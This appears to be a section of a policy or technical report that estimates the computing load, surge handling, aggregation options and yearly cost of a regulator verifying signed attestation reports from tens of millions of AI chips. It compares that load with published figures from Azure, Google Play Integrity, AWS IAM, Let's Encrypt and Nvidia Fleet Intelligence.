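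One of the fastest Luna modules, or seven of the cheapest, could sign every result in the main case with P-256. For 100 million chips reporting every minute, the regulator would need 84 of the fastest, and such devices usually cost tens of thousands of dollars each. P-384 would probably require more modules. Cloud companies have run into the same limit. *Azure Secure Hardware Architecture* (Kelly, 2025) lists "scaling challenges" among the drawbacks of central HSMs that servers reach over a network. Microsoft responded by putting a security chip of its own design in every new Azure server from 2025.

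A regulator could get around the limit more cheaply by combining each second's results into a hash tree, as in the tamper-evident log, and having the HSM sign only the final hash. In the main case, the module would make one signature a second instead of 13,889. Anyone who needed proof of a particular result would receive that signature and 14 hashes totaling 448 bytes.

The HSM could instead sign a certificate each day for a temporary key on each server, and the server would use that key to sign results at full processor speed. A thief who copied the temporary key could forge results only until the certificate expired. Azure Attestation reduces the risk of theft by signing its tokens inside an enclave, a protected area of the processor designed to keep out even Microsoft's operators.

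## Peaks in demand, and combining reports before they are sent

In the main case, 50 million chips reporting hourly send an average of 13,889 reports a second. If each chip reported at its own random time within the hour, the number in any given second would typically differ from the average by about 118, or less than 1%. Much larger peaks come from chips that report at the same time.

### When many chips report at once

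Poor scheduling alone can cause a peak. If every chip reported on the hour, and their clocks agreed to within ten seconds, five million reports a second would arrive for ten seconds and none for the rest of the hour. Giving each chip its own random minute and second to report prevents this.

Chips can also start reporting at the same time when they restart together after a power cut or firmware update, or reconnect after the verifier has been down. If all 50 million return within five minutes, they send 167,000 reports a second, 12 times the hourly average. Checking one P-384 signature on each takes about 112 cores at the slow OpenSSL speed, instead of ten. Traffic rises to 13 Gbit/s, or 67 Gbit/s with post-quantum reports. With the tenfold allowance for work besides signature checks, the verifier would need 12 large servers to keep pace, at about $900,000 a year, and most would sit idle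 nearly all the time. If each chip then waited exactly an hour before its next report, the surge would return every hour.

A restart at one site makes little difference to the load. If 100,000 chips restart within five minutes, they add 333 reports a second, or 2.4% of the average rate. Amazon's data centre in New Carlisle, with an estimated 714,000 chips, would add 17% if it restarted over the same period. Even if 100,000 chips all reported within ten seconds, a verifier with 50% spare capacity would clear the backlog about four seconds after the burst ended.

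A power cut rarely affects more than one region, and owners usually install firmware in stages. A surge from the whole fleet would most likely follow a failure of the verifier, because every chip depends on it. Retries would make that surge larger. If each chip retried every minute, all 50 million would be retrying by the end of an hour's outage, and the verifier would face 833,000 attempts a second.

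### How queues build up and clear

Short queues form even without a surge, because some reports happen to arrive close together. In the simplest textbook model, one core checks the reports, and both the gaps between arrivals and the checking times vary randomly. A report then spends an average of S / (1 − u) at the verifier, where S is the average time to check one report and u is the share of capacity in use. The table uses 0.67 milliseconds for S, the time for one P-384 check.

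| Capacity in use | Average time at the verifier |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 ms |
| 80% | 3.4 ms |
| 90% | 6.7 ms |
| 95% | 13 ms |
| 99% | 67 ms |

Raising utilization from 90% to 99% makes the time ten times as long, but the resulting 67 milliseconds still doesn't matter for an hourly report. The formula stops working at 100%, because the queue no longer settles at an average length.

Backlogs after an outage last much longer. If the verifier is down for a time D and can then process reports at k times their average arrival rate, it takes D / (k − 1) to catch up, because new reports keep arriving and only the spare capacity goes to the old ones.

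| Capacity relative to the average rate | Time to clear a one-hour backlog |
|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 10 hours |
| 1.5 times | 2 hours |
| 2 times | 1 hour |
| 4 times | 20 minutes |
| 12 times | 5.5 minutes |

On the generous estimate, the main case needs 93 cores. A single 96-core server would have only 3% to spare and would take about 31 hours to clear a one-hour backlog. The regulator needs two servers for reliability, and running both at once would clear the backlog in about an hour.

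Longer outages do not leave a larger backlog, because a chip cannot sign a report for an hour in which it received no nonce. Even after a day-long outage, each chip has only one report to send.

Some reports wait far longer than the average. Google Cloud (2025) found that during a May 2025 disruption that affected work on virtual machines, the median delay rose from seconds to minutes and the longest delays rose from minutes to hours. The regulator should therefore pause its alarms for missing reports while a backlog clears, so that it doesn't flag chips whose reports are still in the queue.

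### Outages that lasted longer than their causes

In October 2025, Amazon had a failure that closely resembles what could happen to a verifier. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes a system that holds a lease on each physical server in the Northern Virginia cloud region and must check in with each one every few minutes. A database fault blocked these checks for more than two and a half hours, and leases began to expire. When the database recovered at 2:25 a.m., the system tried to renew leases across the whole fleet. There were so many that the attempts timed out before they finished, and each failure added another attempt to the queue.

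AWS calls this "congestive collapse", and its engineers had no established procedure for it. They eventually limited incoming work and restarted some of the machines, which emptied the queues. By 5:28 a.m., three hours after the database recovered, every server had a lease again. Customers' running machines were unaffected, because a missing lease blocked only new launches and other changes. AI chips that stopped when their licences expired would not have that protection.

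Google had a related problem in June 2025, when systems restarting together overloaded the infrastructure they depended on, according to ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature*. Google said the software lacked "randomized exponential backoff", meaning growing and partly random gaps between retries. Fixing the overload took another two hours and 40 minutes.

Retries also prolonged an outage of almost 18 hours at Microsoft's email service, Exchange Online, on 12 and 13 November 2026. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes the original failure to a hidden Windows defect. The defect appeared when planned maintenance coincided with traffic moved from Teams and the North American peak, a combination the service could normally handle. Infoblox's *Anatomy of a Cascading Failure* (2026) found that connection attempts rose to as much as 68% above normal as mail programs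 kept retrying. Servers that had come back online failed again under the waiting traffic. A 68% rise would by itself overload a verifier with 50% spare capacity.

Infoblox reports that Microsoft's load tests had missed the defect because they used servers with fewer processor cores. AWS is now building tests of its own recovery process. A regulator should rehearse the return of 50 million simulated chips on the machines it will actually use.

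Extra processors don't help if another component reaches capacity first. *Omnipresent availability risks in cloud software* (Hochstein, 2026) lists saturation as one of three areas into which most major cloud incidents fall. GitHub had an outage of almost eight hours in August 2026 when a new peak in traffic saturated its load balancers, the machines that distribute incoming requests. *Tough days at GitHub, a continuing series* (Hochstein, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that automatic scaling failed because it tracked the limits of the main service but not those of a helper program. A verifier's load balancers, nonce store and database all need spare capacity too.

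### Spreading out a surge

The simplest remedy is to have each returning chip wait a random time before it reports. Alternatively, the verifier can accept reports immediately and queue them for checking. The table compares the two approaches for 50 million chips returning within five minutes.

| Response | Highest checking rate | Average added delay | Longest added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every report on arrival | 167,000 a second | almost none | almost none |
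| Random delay of up to 15 minutes | 56,000 a second | 7.5 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Random delay of up to an hour | 13,889 a second | 30 minutes | 1 hour |
| Queue, with twice the average capacity | 27,778 a second | 12.5 minutes | 25 minutes |

The queue would grow to about 42 million reports, which would take up 420 GB, or 2.1 TB with post-quantum signatures. That fits on one drive, though the network has to carry the full surge. The verifier should check each nonce on arrival, which takes microseconds, and leave only the signatures for later. If it checked nonces after the wait, most would have passed their one-minute limit, and the chips would have to start again, much as Amazon's servers did.

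Lengthening the gap between retries reduces the load during an outage. A chip that waits one minute after its first failure, then two, four, eight and so on, retries five times in the first hour instead of 60. Across the fleet, the rate at the end of that hour is about 83,000 attempts a second instead of 833,000. The drawback is that chips take longer to reconnect, because a chip whose latest attempt failed just before the verifier recovered waits about as long as it has already been failing before it tries again. The regulator can limit this delay by capping the gap at, say, an hour. The gaps also need to vary randomly, or chips that failed at the same time will keep retrying at the same time.

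Owners might run software that ignores these rules, but the verifier can also control the pace. If machines keep a connection open and wait for a nonce, the verifier can choose to issue nonces no faster than it can check the replies. It must also limit how much work it puts in its own queue. Amazon's lease system, like the verifier, started its own exchanges, and it collapsed because it took on more than it could finish in time. AWS plans to limit incoming work in another of its systems based on the length of the queue.

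Regional verifiers reduce the number of chips that one failure can affect. With four equal regions, each verifier receives about 3,500 reports a second, and losing one interrupts reports from 12.5 million chips. If the other three take over, each must handle a third more than its normal load. With two regions, the remaining verifier must handle twice its normal load. Splitting the service adds no delay in normal use, but every region needs an up-to-date copy of its part of the register and of any part it might take over.

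Redirecting a failed region's traffic to other regions can spread the failure. Microsoft divides its network into partitions to contain faults, but in November traffic redirected from failed servers helped bring down others. Infoblox saw Exchange traffic collapse around the world within about 20 minutes. A regulator that only collects reports could avoid this by letting chips in a failed region report later.

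### One report for each rack

Combining reports lowers both the peak and the average load. If one controller reported for each 72-GPU rack, 50 million reports an hour would fall to 694,000, or 193 a second. If every rack returned within five minutes, the verifier would receive about 2,300 reports a second, a sixth of its ordinary load when reports are not combined. Many GPUs are instead in servers of eight, and one report per server would bring the main case to about 1,700 a second.

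In one design, a rack controller would check all 72 of its own GPUs, following the same steps as a central verifier, and send the regulator one signed summary. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) describes a local verifier for Nvidia GPUs that also replaces the root certificate with its own trusted copy, so that a compromised driver cannot supply a false one.

The regulator must then trust a controller that belongs to the company it is checking. Someone who altered the controller's software or extracted its key could report 72 healthy GPUs from an empty rack. To make this harder, the controller could run a checking program approved by the regulator and attest to that program in each summary. This is recursive attestation, in which the regulator verifies the checking program and relies on it to verify everything else.

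*Using Recursive Attestation to Scale Trust in Modern Heterogeneous Cloud Architectures* (Jing, Steiner and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system for cloud customers. One trusted agent checks the machines, and customers check only the agent and its policy. The design does not cover physical tampering or side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from signs such as timing or power use. That would be a serious gap for a regulator, because the chips' owners keep the racks in their own buildings.

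A summary can also leave out which devices did not pass. *RADIS* (2018) describes group schemes that send the verifier only the number of devices that passed. If 71 of 72 GPUs pass, the regulator needs to know which one did not. One bit per GPU would identify it and add nine bytes to the summary.

### Sending only a hash of the reports

In the other design, the controller passes the regulator's nonce to all 72 GPUs, collects their signed reports without evaluating them, and builds a hash tree from them, like the one for the tamper-evident log. It signs the root, the single hash at the top, and sends it to the regulator, while the reports stay with the owner. *Resource-constrained Remote Attestation of Smart Meters Using Merkle Trees* (2026) applies hash trees to electricity meters.

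Once the regulator has the root, the owner can no longer change the reports without detection. The root does not show that the reports are valid, since 72 files of random data would also produce one, but the regulator can pick a report at random to check. The owner then has to send that report and the seven hashes (224 bytes) that connect it to the root. For a site with 100,000 chips, each check would take 17 hashes. *Merkle Trees Minimize Verifier Complexity in the ROM* (2026) proves that, in a standard idealised model, schemes built only on hash functions cannot substantially reduce this work.

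The regulator checks the GPU's own signature on each report it requests, so it does not have to trust the controller for those reports. If it requested one report from every rack each hour, it would check 193 reports and 193 roots a second, together less than 3% of the number of reports in the main case. If one GPU were missing from a rack and the controller had invented its report, each request would have a 1-in-72 chance of exposing this. The regulator would have a 29% chance of discovering it within a day and a 90% chance within a week. If the whole rack were missing, the first request would expose it.

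A controller could send both a summary and a root. The regulator would act on the summary and use the root to audit it. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) uses a similar structure for timing measurements from cloud GPUs, with a short summary for the verifier and a hash of the archived raw data.

Sun and Evans (2026), in *Composable Attestation*, also consider aggregate signatures, which merge many signatures into one. The verifier may still have to process every component's hash, and Sun and Evans report no measurements. Their main example, BLS, would be a poor choice for new chips because a large quantum computer could break it.

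### What tests of group attestation have found

Most published tests concern large groups of small connected devices. In the usual method, described in *A Survey on Hardware Approaches for Remote Attestation in Network Infrastructures* (2020), the devices form a tree, and each one checks those below it and passes a combined report upwards. The first such scheme, SEDA, lets a central verifier assess a million devices in seconds, according to *SEDAT* (2021).

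In *ESAU*, Hsu, Hu and colleagues (2026) compare the computing that several schemes require. SEDA's verifier checks one signature however many devices there are, which takes 0.07 milliseconds on their laptop. Checking 100,000 signatures one at a time would take seven seconds, so SEDA saves only that much signature checking for 100,000 devices. The signatures are 1,024-bit RSA, which is too weak for a new system. With P-384, the saving would be about 67 seconds on the slow software.

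ESAU took between 1.7 and 3.2 seconds to attest 100,000 simulated devices, depending on the shape of the tree. Hsu and colleagues based the simulation on delays measured on one Raspberry Pi, a small computer. ESAU uses a cloud server as the verifier but lets the devices' owner detect tampering by the server. By their formula, the owner's part takes about eight microseconds per device, or 0.8 seconds for 100,000. A regulator that wanted similar protection against a cloud company would also have to do some work for every chip.

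Jing and colleagues tested their recursive system on two machines and found that attestation slowed program startup by less than 3%. They did not measure how much the system reduced a central verifier's work. No published test appears to have measured that reduction for racks of GPUs.

Group schemes also let one fault affect many devices. *SEDAT* warns that an attacker can disturb a large network by targeting a single device. In a rack, a broken controller would stop 72 GPUs from reporting.

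### Whether the load requires combining

Reports do not need to be combined in the main case or during surges. Even with the tenfold allowance, checking individual reports takes about 93 cores, so sending one report per rack would save only about $75,000 a year in server costs. Random delays spread out surges at no extra cost.

The hash-tree design could save the regulator more on storage, because the owners would pay to keep the full reports. But the regulator can already avoid most of that cost by storing only the parts that change.

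Combining reports saves more if 100 million chips report every minute. Sending one report per rack would reduce the estimate from 117 servers costing $8.8 million a year to two costing about $150,000. Combining reports would also help if every CPU, switch chip and network adapter had to report.

For hourly reports, the regulator would save very little money by giving up direct checks on most chips. If each controller instead forwarded all 72 signed reports in one message, the verifier would still check every GPU's signature but would manage 694,000 connections instead of 50 million.

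## Verification volumes that large operators have published

No published volume matches the regulator's task exactly. Google reports the largest number of device checks. Its service for Android apps handles about 17 times as many as the main case would produce, but most of them take less work than checking a chip's report. Cloud companies' checks on their own servers are more like the regulator's but far less frequent. Nvidia already checks signed reports from AI chips, though probably only about one a second.

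The comparisons below give every volume as an average per second. One billion events a day is 11,574 a second, so the main case's 1.2 billion reports a day come to 13,889 a second.

### Cloud companies checking their own servers

Microsoft's cloud, Azure, checks each server's start-up record before it lets the server handle customers' data. Microsoft's *Measured boot and host attestation* describes how the record works. As the server starts, it hashes each piece of software and passes the hash to its TPM, the small security chip on the motherboard. The TPM joins each new hash to the value it already holds and hashes the two together:

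new value = hash(old value + new measurement)

The final value depends on every measurement and their order. Software can read the value or add to it but cannot set it, so a malicious program that has left a trace cannot remove that trace without restarting the server. The server also keeps a log of the individual measurements.

The check then has four steps.

1. The server sends its log, backed by the TPM, to the Host Attestation Service. Each Azure cluster has its own copy of this service in a locked-down environment.
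2. The service compares the log with a policy. For example, the server must have the right keys for approving start-up software, and debugging must be off.
3. If the server passes, the service issues credentials that only that server can unlock. The server uses them to obtain further permissions.
4. If the server fails, the rest of Azure stops communicating with it. Engineers have to find the cause before it can join or rejoin the fleet.

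Microsoft does not say how many of these checks it makes, but its *Platform integrity and security overview* describes a fleet of "millions of servers", with thousands more joining every day and thousands restarting or undergoing repair. If that adds up to 20,000 checks a day, Azure makes about one every four seconds across all its clusters. Even if it checked five million servers every hour, the rate would be 1,389 a second, a tenth of the rate in the main case.

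Google installs its own security chip, Titan, in servers, and Amazon uses its Nitro hardware to check a server's firmware before the server starts. The companies' best-known descriptions of these systems cover the design but not the number of checks, and no figure for Meta's servers is widely known. The rates are probably low. A company with ten million servers, each restarting once a month, would make about four start-up checks a second.

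Azure is therefore good evidence that a large operator can make attestation a condition of joining its network, but it provides little evidence about handling thousands of reports a second, because servers rarely restart.

### Phones and apps

Google says apps make over 20 billion checks a day with its Play Integrity service, or about 231,000 a second. Android apps such as banking apps and games can use the service to verify that they are running, unaltered, on a genuine phone.

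Google's *Make a standard API request* sets out the usual procedure.

1. The app prepares in advance, for example when the user opens it, and Google stores part of the attestation information on the phone.
2. When the user does something that needs protection, such as submitting a game score, the app hashes the details and asks for a token.
3. The app receives a signed and encrypted token containing that hash, and passes it to the developer's server.
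4. The developer's server sends the token to Google, which decrypts it, verifies it and returns a verdict on the phone and the app.
5. The developer decides whether to allow the action.

The hash ties each token to one action. Google also withholds the verdict if someone submits the same token repeatedly, so it has to track used tokens, much as a regulator would track nonces. Google does this at 17 times the regulator's rate.

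Most of these checks take less work than checking a chip's report, because part of the result is already on the phone. 9to5Google (2024) reported that a redesign cut the device signals that Google's servers collect and evaluate by about 90%, which made verdicts up to 80% faster. Google planned to move every app to the new version in May 2025, so most of the 20 billion checks are probably the lighter kind.

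An app can also request a "classic" check, which is closer to what a regulator would do. The developer's server supplies a nonce, and the answer takes a few seconds instead of a few hundred milliseconds. Google's *Make a classic API request* advises developers to use these more resource-intensive checks less often, for instance to protect especially valuable actions. Google's total does not separate the two kinds. If 6% of the checks were classic, their number would equal the number of checks the regulator would make in the main case.

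Google limits each app to 10,000 requests a day by default, and developers have to ask for a higher limit, according to Google's *Overview of the Play Integrity API*. A regulator would have firmer control over demand because it would set the reporting schedule itself.

Google publishes an even larger number for its malware scanner, Play Protect, which scans over 350 billion apps a day, or about four million a second. That number is not useful for estimating a regulator's load, because phones do much of the scanning themselves and a scan does not require a server to check a device's signature.

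Apple's equivalent, App Attest, leaves most of the work to app developers. The phone creates a key for an app, and Apple certifies it. According to Apple's *Validating apps that connect to your server*, the developer's server checks the certificates once and stores the public key, then checks only one signature per request. A regulator that stored the results of its certificate checks would work in almost the same way.

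Each signed request also includes a counter that must be higher than the last. If a thief copied a phone's key and used it on another device while the original was still active, the two counters would soon conflict and some requests would fail. A counter in each chip's report would help expose a copied key in the same way, unless the thief had taken the original chip offline. Apple also gives developers a measure of how many keys a phone has attested. A high number could mean someone is using one compromised phone to vouch for many altered copies of an app.

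There is no public total for App Attest checks, and Apple could not easily count those that happen on developers' own servers. A developer's question on Apple's forum, *Questions About App Attestation Rate Limiting and AppID-Level Quotas*, cites the company's advice to add no more than 10 million new users a day per app, or about 116 a second. At that pace, a regulator could register 50 million chips in five days.

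### Licences, cloud requests and web certificates

Other large services make or check signatures without examining a device's state. Their volumes help indicate what cryptographic infrastructure can handle, but the work required for each signature or check varies greatly.

Microsoft's Windows licensing service confirms that customers may use their copies of Windows, desktop applications and games. Shekhar (2025) says in *Announcing* that the service processes billions of licensing requests and related cryptographic operations each day. If "billions" means at least two billion, the service averages at least 23,000 requests and operations a second, or 1.7 times the main case. But one request may involve several operations, so there could be fewer requests than reports to the regulator.

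Licensing also requires Microsoft to keep private keys secret, whereas checking a chip's report takes only public keys. The licensing service therefore runs in protected virtual machines and keeps its keys in hardware security modules (HSMs). Its closest counterpart in a chip scheme would be licence renewal, in which the regulator signs permission for each chip to keep running. Hourly licences for 50 million chips would require 1.2 billion signatures a day. The proposal to put 10,000 separately licensed security blocks on each chip would require about 5.6 billion a day, even though each block would need a new licence only every 90 days.

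Shekhar describes the service as the highest-throughput cryptographic workload that Azure has run, and says Microsoft built special HSM features for it. The announcement doesn't give the number of modules, their cost or the share of operations that use them, so it makes large-scale licensing look feasible but not necessarily cheap. Microsoft ran the service in its own data centres before moving it to Azure, so this volume does not depend on a public cloud.

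Identity and Access Management (IAM), the system that controls access to Amazon's cloud, has by far the largest published volume. It handles 1.2 billion calls a second, according to IT Brew's *How AWS IAM stays busy behind the scenes* (2025), compared with about 400 million in 2021. AWS says IAM handled a couple of thousand a second in 2011. The regulator would receive as many reports in a day as IAM now handles calls in a second.

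These calls take much less computation to process. For each one, IAM decides whether a caller may do something, such as read a file. Customers usually sign their requests with HMAC, which means they hash each request together with a secret they share with Amazon. Amazon repeats the calculation and compares the results.

If checking each IAM call takes one microsecond of processor time, 1.2 billion calls a second need about 1,200 processor cores. The same number of P-384 checks would need about 800,000 cores at the slow OpenSSL speed. IAM's load is therefore about 130 times the regulator's main-case load for signature checks when measured by processor time, compared with 86,400 times when measured by the number of checks.

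HMAC would be a risky way for chips to sign reports, because the regulator would have to hold every chip's secret and anyone who stole the secrets could forge reports. According to AWS, Amazon also offers SigV4a, a version in which it verifies requests with only the public half of a key pair. SigV4a is closer to how chips would sign reports, but Amazon does not give its share of the total.

IAM's design may be more useful to a regulator than its volume. Changes to permissions can take several seconds or longer to reach every part of the system, a delay Amazon accepts in return for fast, reliable decisions. A regulator could also distribute copies of its register to regional verifiers and accept a similar delay in updating them. A revoked chip might pass one more check before the update arrived, but this would matter little if chips reported hourly.

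Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit much smaller than Amazon, issues more web certificates than anyone else. It said in late 2025 that it often issued ten million a day, or about 116 a second. Each certificate takes more work than verifying a chip's report, because Let's Encrypt has to confirm that the applicant controls the website, sign the certificate with a protected key and record it in public logs.

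Let's Encrypt also used to answer queries about whether certificates were still valid. In early 2025 it received about 340 billion a month, or roughly 130,000 a second. A content delivery network, a set of servers that keep copies of data close to users, answered most of them. About 15,000 a second reached Let's Encrypt's own servers, slightly more than the regulator's 13,889 reports a second. Each query took less work than a report would, because the queries were unsigned and the servers could return answers that Let's Encrypt had signed in advance.

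Let's Encrypt ended this service in August 2025 and now publishes lists of revoked certificates instead, an option also open to chip manufacturers.

### What Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence already does

Fleet Intelligence is the only service here that collects signed reports from AI chips. Nvidia designed it mainly to help customers find faults and underused equipment. In December 2025, Nvidia called it optional and said its GPUs had no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors. Before Fleet Intelligence became a requirement, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* described a report that Southeast Asian cloud providers had to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners.

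Nvidia has since said it will require the tool for neoclouds outside the US, but Voltgrid News noted that the company had not said when they must comply, which GPU generations the rule covers or what happens to operators that refuse. One American supplier with customers in Malaysia told Martin that it would gladly adopt the tool if that helped it get approval to sell GPUs there.

The agent, a program on each server, records power use, temperature, memory errors, network activity and how busy the GPUs are. It also lists the installed hardware and software. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* reports that the service combines these readings with communication delays and other measurements to estimate where the equipment is.

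NVIDIA's *Configuration* gives the default interval for each kind of data. The next table applies these intervals to fleets of 100,000 and 50 million GPUs. It assumes eight GPUs per server, one health message and one inventory message from each server, and a separate attestation from each GPU.

| Data | Default interval | 100,000 GPUs | 50 million GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health readings | 1 minute | 208 a second | 104,000 a second |
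| Inventory | 1 hour | 3.5 a second | 1,740 a second |
| Attestation | 24 hours | 1.2 a second | 579 a second |

Operators evidently find minute-by-minute data useful for maintenance. But Nvidia describes GPU signatures only for attestation data, so a server can process the frequent health messages without checking each one for a GPU signature. The regulator's one-minute stress case would be much more demanding, because every message would carry a signature from the chip.

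The operator can shorten the attestation interval to as little as five minutes. If all 100,000 GPUs attested that often, Nvidia would receive 333 reports a second. With 50 million GPUs, the rate would be about 167,000 a second, 12 times the main case.

The operator can also switch attestation off, because the setting is in a file on its own server. That is reasonable in a maintenance tool, but a compliance scheme would have to treat missing attestations as failures. Otherwise an operator could hide altered firmware by changing the setting.

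Nvidia's own service checks the attestations, and Nvidia says customers see the results on a dashboard. According to the *Fleet Intelligence* release notes, customers can also request a PDF inventory report digitally signed by Nvidia. An export-control auditor from BIS could therefore check one signature for an entire inventory. This would leave the government with almost no work, but the auditor would have to trust Nvidia's checks and the data the agent supplied.

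One hundred thousand GPUs are only 0.5% of the roughly 20 million AI chips that the five largest designers had shipped by late 2025, and about 1% of Nvidia's share. The number that attest may be lower, because Fleet Intelligence also monitors Hopper, Ampere and Ada Lovelace GPUs, which it cannot attest. Nvidia has not published a breakdown.

Two of the faults Nvidia has fixed would cause trouble in a regulator's register, and extra processing capacity would not have prevented either. One version of Fleet Intelligence listed duplicate serial numbers for GB200 GPUs. In a register organized by serial number, two such chips could look like one, and a thief could remove either without leaving an obvious gap. The other fault stopped the agent from sending a server's initial details if the management software could not detect one of its GPUs, so a single faulty GPU could keep the working GPUs beside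 it out of the inventory.

### The rates side by side

The table compares average rates with the main case. "Work per event" is relative to checking a Hopper-style report with P-384 signatures.

| Class | What the figure counts | Events per second | Compared with the main case | Work per event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | 50 million chips, daily | 579 | 1/24 | the same |
| Regulator | 50 million chips, hourly | 13,889 | 1 | the same |
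| Regulator | 100 million chips, every minute | 1.67 million | 120 times | the same |
| Device attestation | Azure servers joining or rejoining the fleet | probably below 1 | below 1/13,000 | similar |
| Device attestation | Play Integrity checks | over 231,000 | 17 times | mostly lighter |
| Other requests | Windows licensing requests and operations | at least 23,000 | at least 1.7 times | often heavier, with secret keys to protect |
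| Other requests | Amazon IAM calls | 1.2 billion | 86,400 times | hundreds of times lighter |
| Other requests | Let's Encrypt certificates | 116 | 1/120 | heavier |
| Other requests | Let's Encrypt status queries, early 2025 | about 130,000 | 9 times | much lighter |
| AI chips | Fleet Intelligence attestations | up to 1.2 | 1/12,000 | the same |

Only Fleet Intelligence matches the main case in both the type of device and the type of check. The main case would have 12,000 times its report rate, because 500 times as many chips would each report 24 times as often. Azure runs a similar check on servers, but Microsoft's information supports only a rough guess at its rate.

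Play Integrity is the best evidence that one organization can run device attestation at the regulator's scale. Its average rate is well above the main case, but below the 833,000 reports a second that 50 million chips would send if they reported every minute. No attestation service in the table reaches that rate. The IAM and Let's Encrypt figures show that companies can receive and answer enormous numbers of messages, but they are little evidence about checking P-384 signatures.

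These services also differ from a regulator's in how much reason the senders have to cheat. Microsoft checks servers that it bought and keeps in data centres it controls. It looks for maintenance mistakes and for tampering by suppliers or intruders, and it can disconnect a server that fails the check and take it apart. A regulator would receive reports from companies that have a financial reason to deceive it and can open and modify the hardware. If a chip abroad failed a check, the regulator might have to negotiate access to the building before anyone could inspect the chip.

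Phones are a better guide to hostile senders, because cheats and fraudsters often own the phones they attack. People who modify Android phones have passed Google's checks with keys extracted from other devices, and Google revokes such keys when it finds them. An AI server can cost hundreds of times as much as a phone, so its owner could justify a much more expensive attack. Google recommends that developers combine Play Integrity with other signals. A regulator would likewise need sales records and physical inspections to catch smugglers whose forged reports passed every check.

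## The yearly bill, and the cases that need a person

In the main case, where 50 million chips report hourly, the service would cost about $6.4 million a year to run, mostly for engineers' pay. If a person had to look into every chip that stops reporting, the yearly bill would be about $120 million.

### What the service costs to run

The table below uses the server and storage prices given earlier and keeps the tenfold allowance for computing other than signature checks. Each of the two sites can handle twice the average load on its own and stores a year of post-quantum reports, keeping only the parts that change. The traffic row covers sending the verifier's replies and copying records to the second site, at about $0.02 a gigabyte.

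Keeping one engineer on duty at all hours takes about five people, because a year has 8,760 hours and a full-time employee works about 1,800 of them. The estimate assumes a staff of 20, with ten people to keep two engineers on duty at all times and ten more to maintain the software, register and security. It assumes each person costs $250,000 a year, including benefits and overheads. For the largest fleet, it assumes a staff of 40.

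| Yearly cost | 20 million chips, daily | 50 million chips, hourly | 100 million chips, every minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | $12,000 | $300,000 | $35.1 million |
| Traffic | $1,000 | $61,000 | $7.3 million |
| Storage | $17,000 | $1.0 million | $125.3 million |
| Engineers | $5 million | $5 million | $10 million |
| **Total** | **$5.0 million** | **$6.4 million** | **$178 million** |

The main case handles 60 times as many reports as the smallest case but costs only about a quarter more, because both need the same team. In the largest case, storage makes up 70% of the total. Moving the records to Amazon's cheapest archive would cut that total to about $58 million. Retrieval from the archive is slow, but that hardly matters for old reports that an auditor might never request.

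The table leaves out the cost of building the service, which would be a one-time $25 million if 50 engineers worked on it for two years at the same pay. It also leaves out whatever manufacturers spend on adding the necessary functions to their chips.

### When a chip falls silent

A correct signature passes every time, so the cryptography itself raises almost no false alarms. They come from ordinary faults and repairs.

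Suppose 0.02% of the 50 million chips, or 10,000, stop reporting each day for such reasons. If an employee spends 20 minutes on each case, perhaps to contact the owner and read the reply, a day's cases would take 3,333 hours, which is eight hours' work for 417 people. To cover weekends and employees' holidays, the regulator would need to employ about 680 people. At $120,000 each, they would cost $81 million a year.

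Meta's failure data suggest that 0.02% a day is about right, or a little low. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s. It attributes about 59% of them, or about 246, to the GPUs, including their memory. That is a daily fault rate of 0.028% per GPU. At the same rate, a fleet of 50 million would have about 14,000 faults a day.

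The range is wider for older Meta clusters. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) reports 2.3 failures a day per thousand servers in one cluster and 6.5 in another, with eight A100 GPUs in each server. Fifty million GPUs in such servers would produce between 15,000 and 41,000 failures a day, though some would be in parts of the server other than the GPUs.

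Both sources count failures that interrupted computing jobs, but the regulator needs to know how many failures would become cases. A restart fixes some faults within minutes, and a one-day grace period would keep those from becoming cases. On the other hand, technicians often take a whole server out of service to replace one GPU, which also stops the seven working GPUs beside it from reporting. The verifier should treat those eight missing chips as one case.

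The number of cases depends on how many chips there are and hardly at all on how often they report. A fleet of 20 million would have about 5,600 faults a day. Checking each by hand would cost $45 million a year, nine times as much as running the service that detects them.

### Matching silent chips with repair records

Data centres usually keep electronic records of their repairs. If owners had to send these records to the regulator with the affected chips' serial numbers, software could match most silent chips to a known fault. The table starts from 14,000 cases a day and uses the same 20 minutes for each case that remains.

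| Share of cases that software resolves | Cases left each day | Staff on the payroll | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14,000 | 950 | $114 million |
| 90% | 1,400 | 95 | $11 million |
| 95% | 700 | 47 | $5.7 million |
| 99% | 140 | 9 | $1.1 million |

No published figure shows what share is realistic. Large cloud companies own most of the chips and could probably send complete records automatically. A small firm with a few hundred GPUs might send them late or not at all, so the regulator's staff would likely spend much of their time on a minority of the chips.

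A smuggler could also file a repair record, so the record should only postpone the case. The software should close the case when the chip reports again or when its manufacturer confirms receipt of the broken part. Some owners destroy faulty parts on site to protect data. For those chips, the regulator would need other evidence or a rule requiring the owner to return the processor.

### How many of the alarms would be real

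If 100 of the 10,000 chips that stop reporting in a day were diverted, 1% of the alarms would be real. If matching then resolved 95% of the 9,900 innocent cases, investigators would be left with 495 of them and the 100 diverted chips, so about 17% of the remaining alarms would be real.

The figure of 100 a day is hard to check. Tavenner cites an estimate that more than 450,000 chips were smuggled into China in two years, or roughly 620 a day. But many of those chips probably never reached the data centre they were meant for, so they would never have started reporting. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the capacity smuggled to China through 2025 at 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, with a median of 660,000. The top of that range is more than five times the bottom, and the share of alarms that are real is at least as uncertain.

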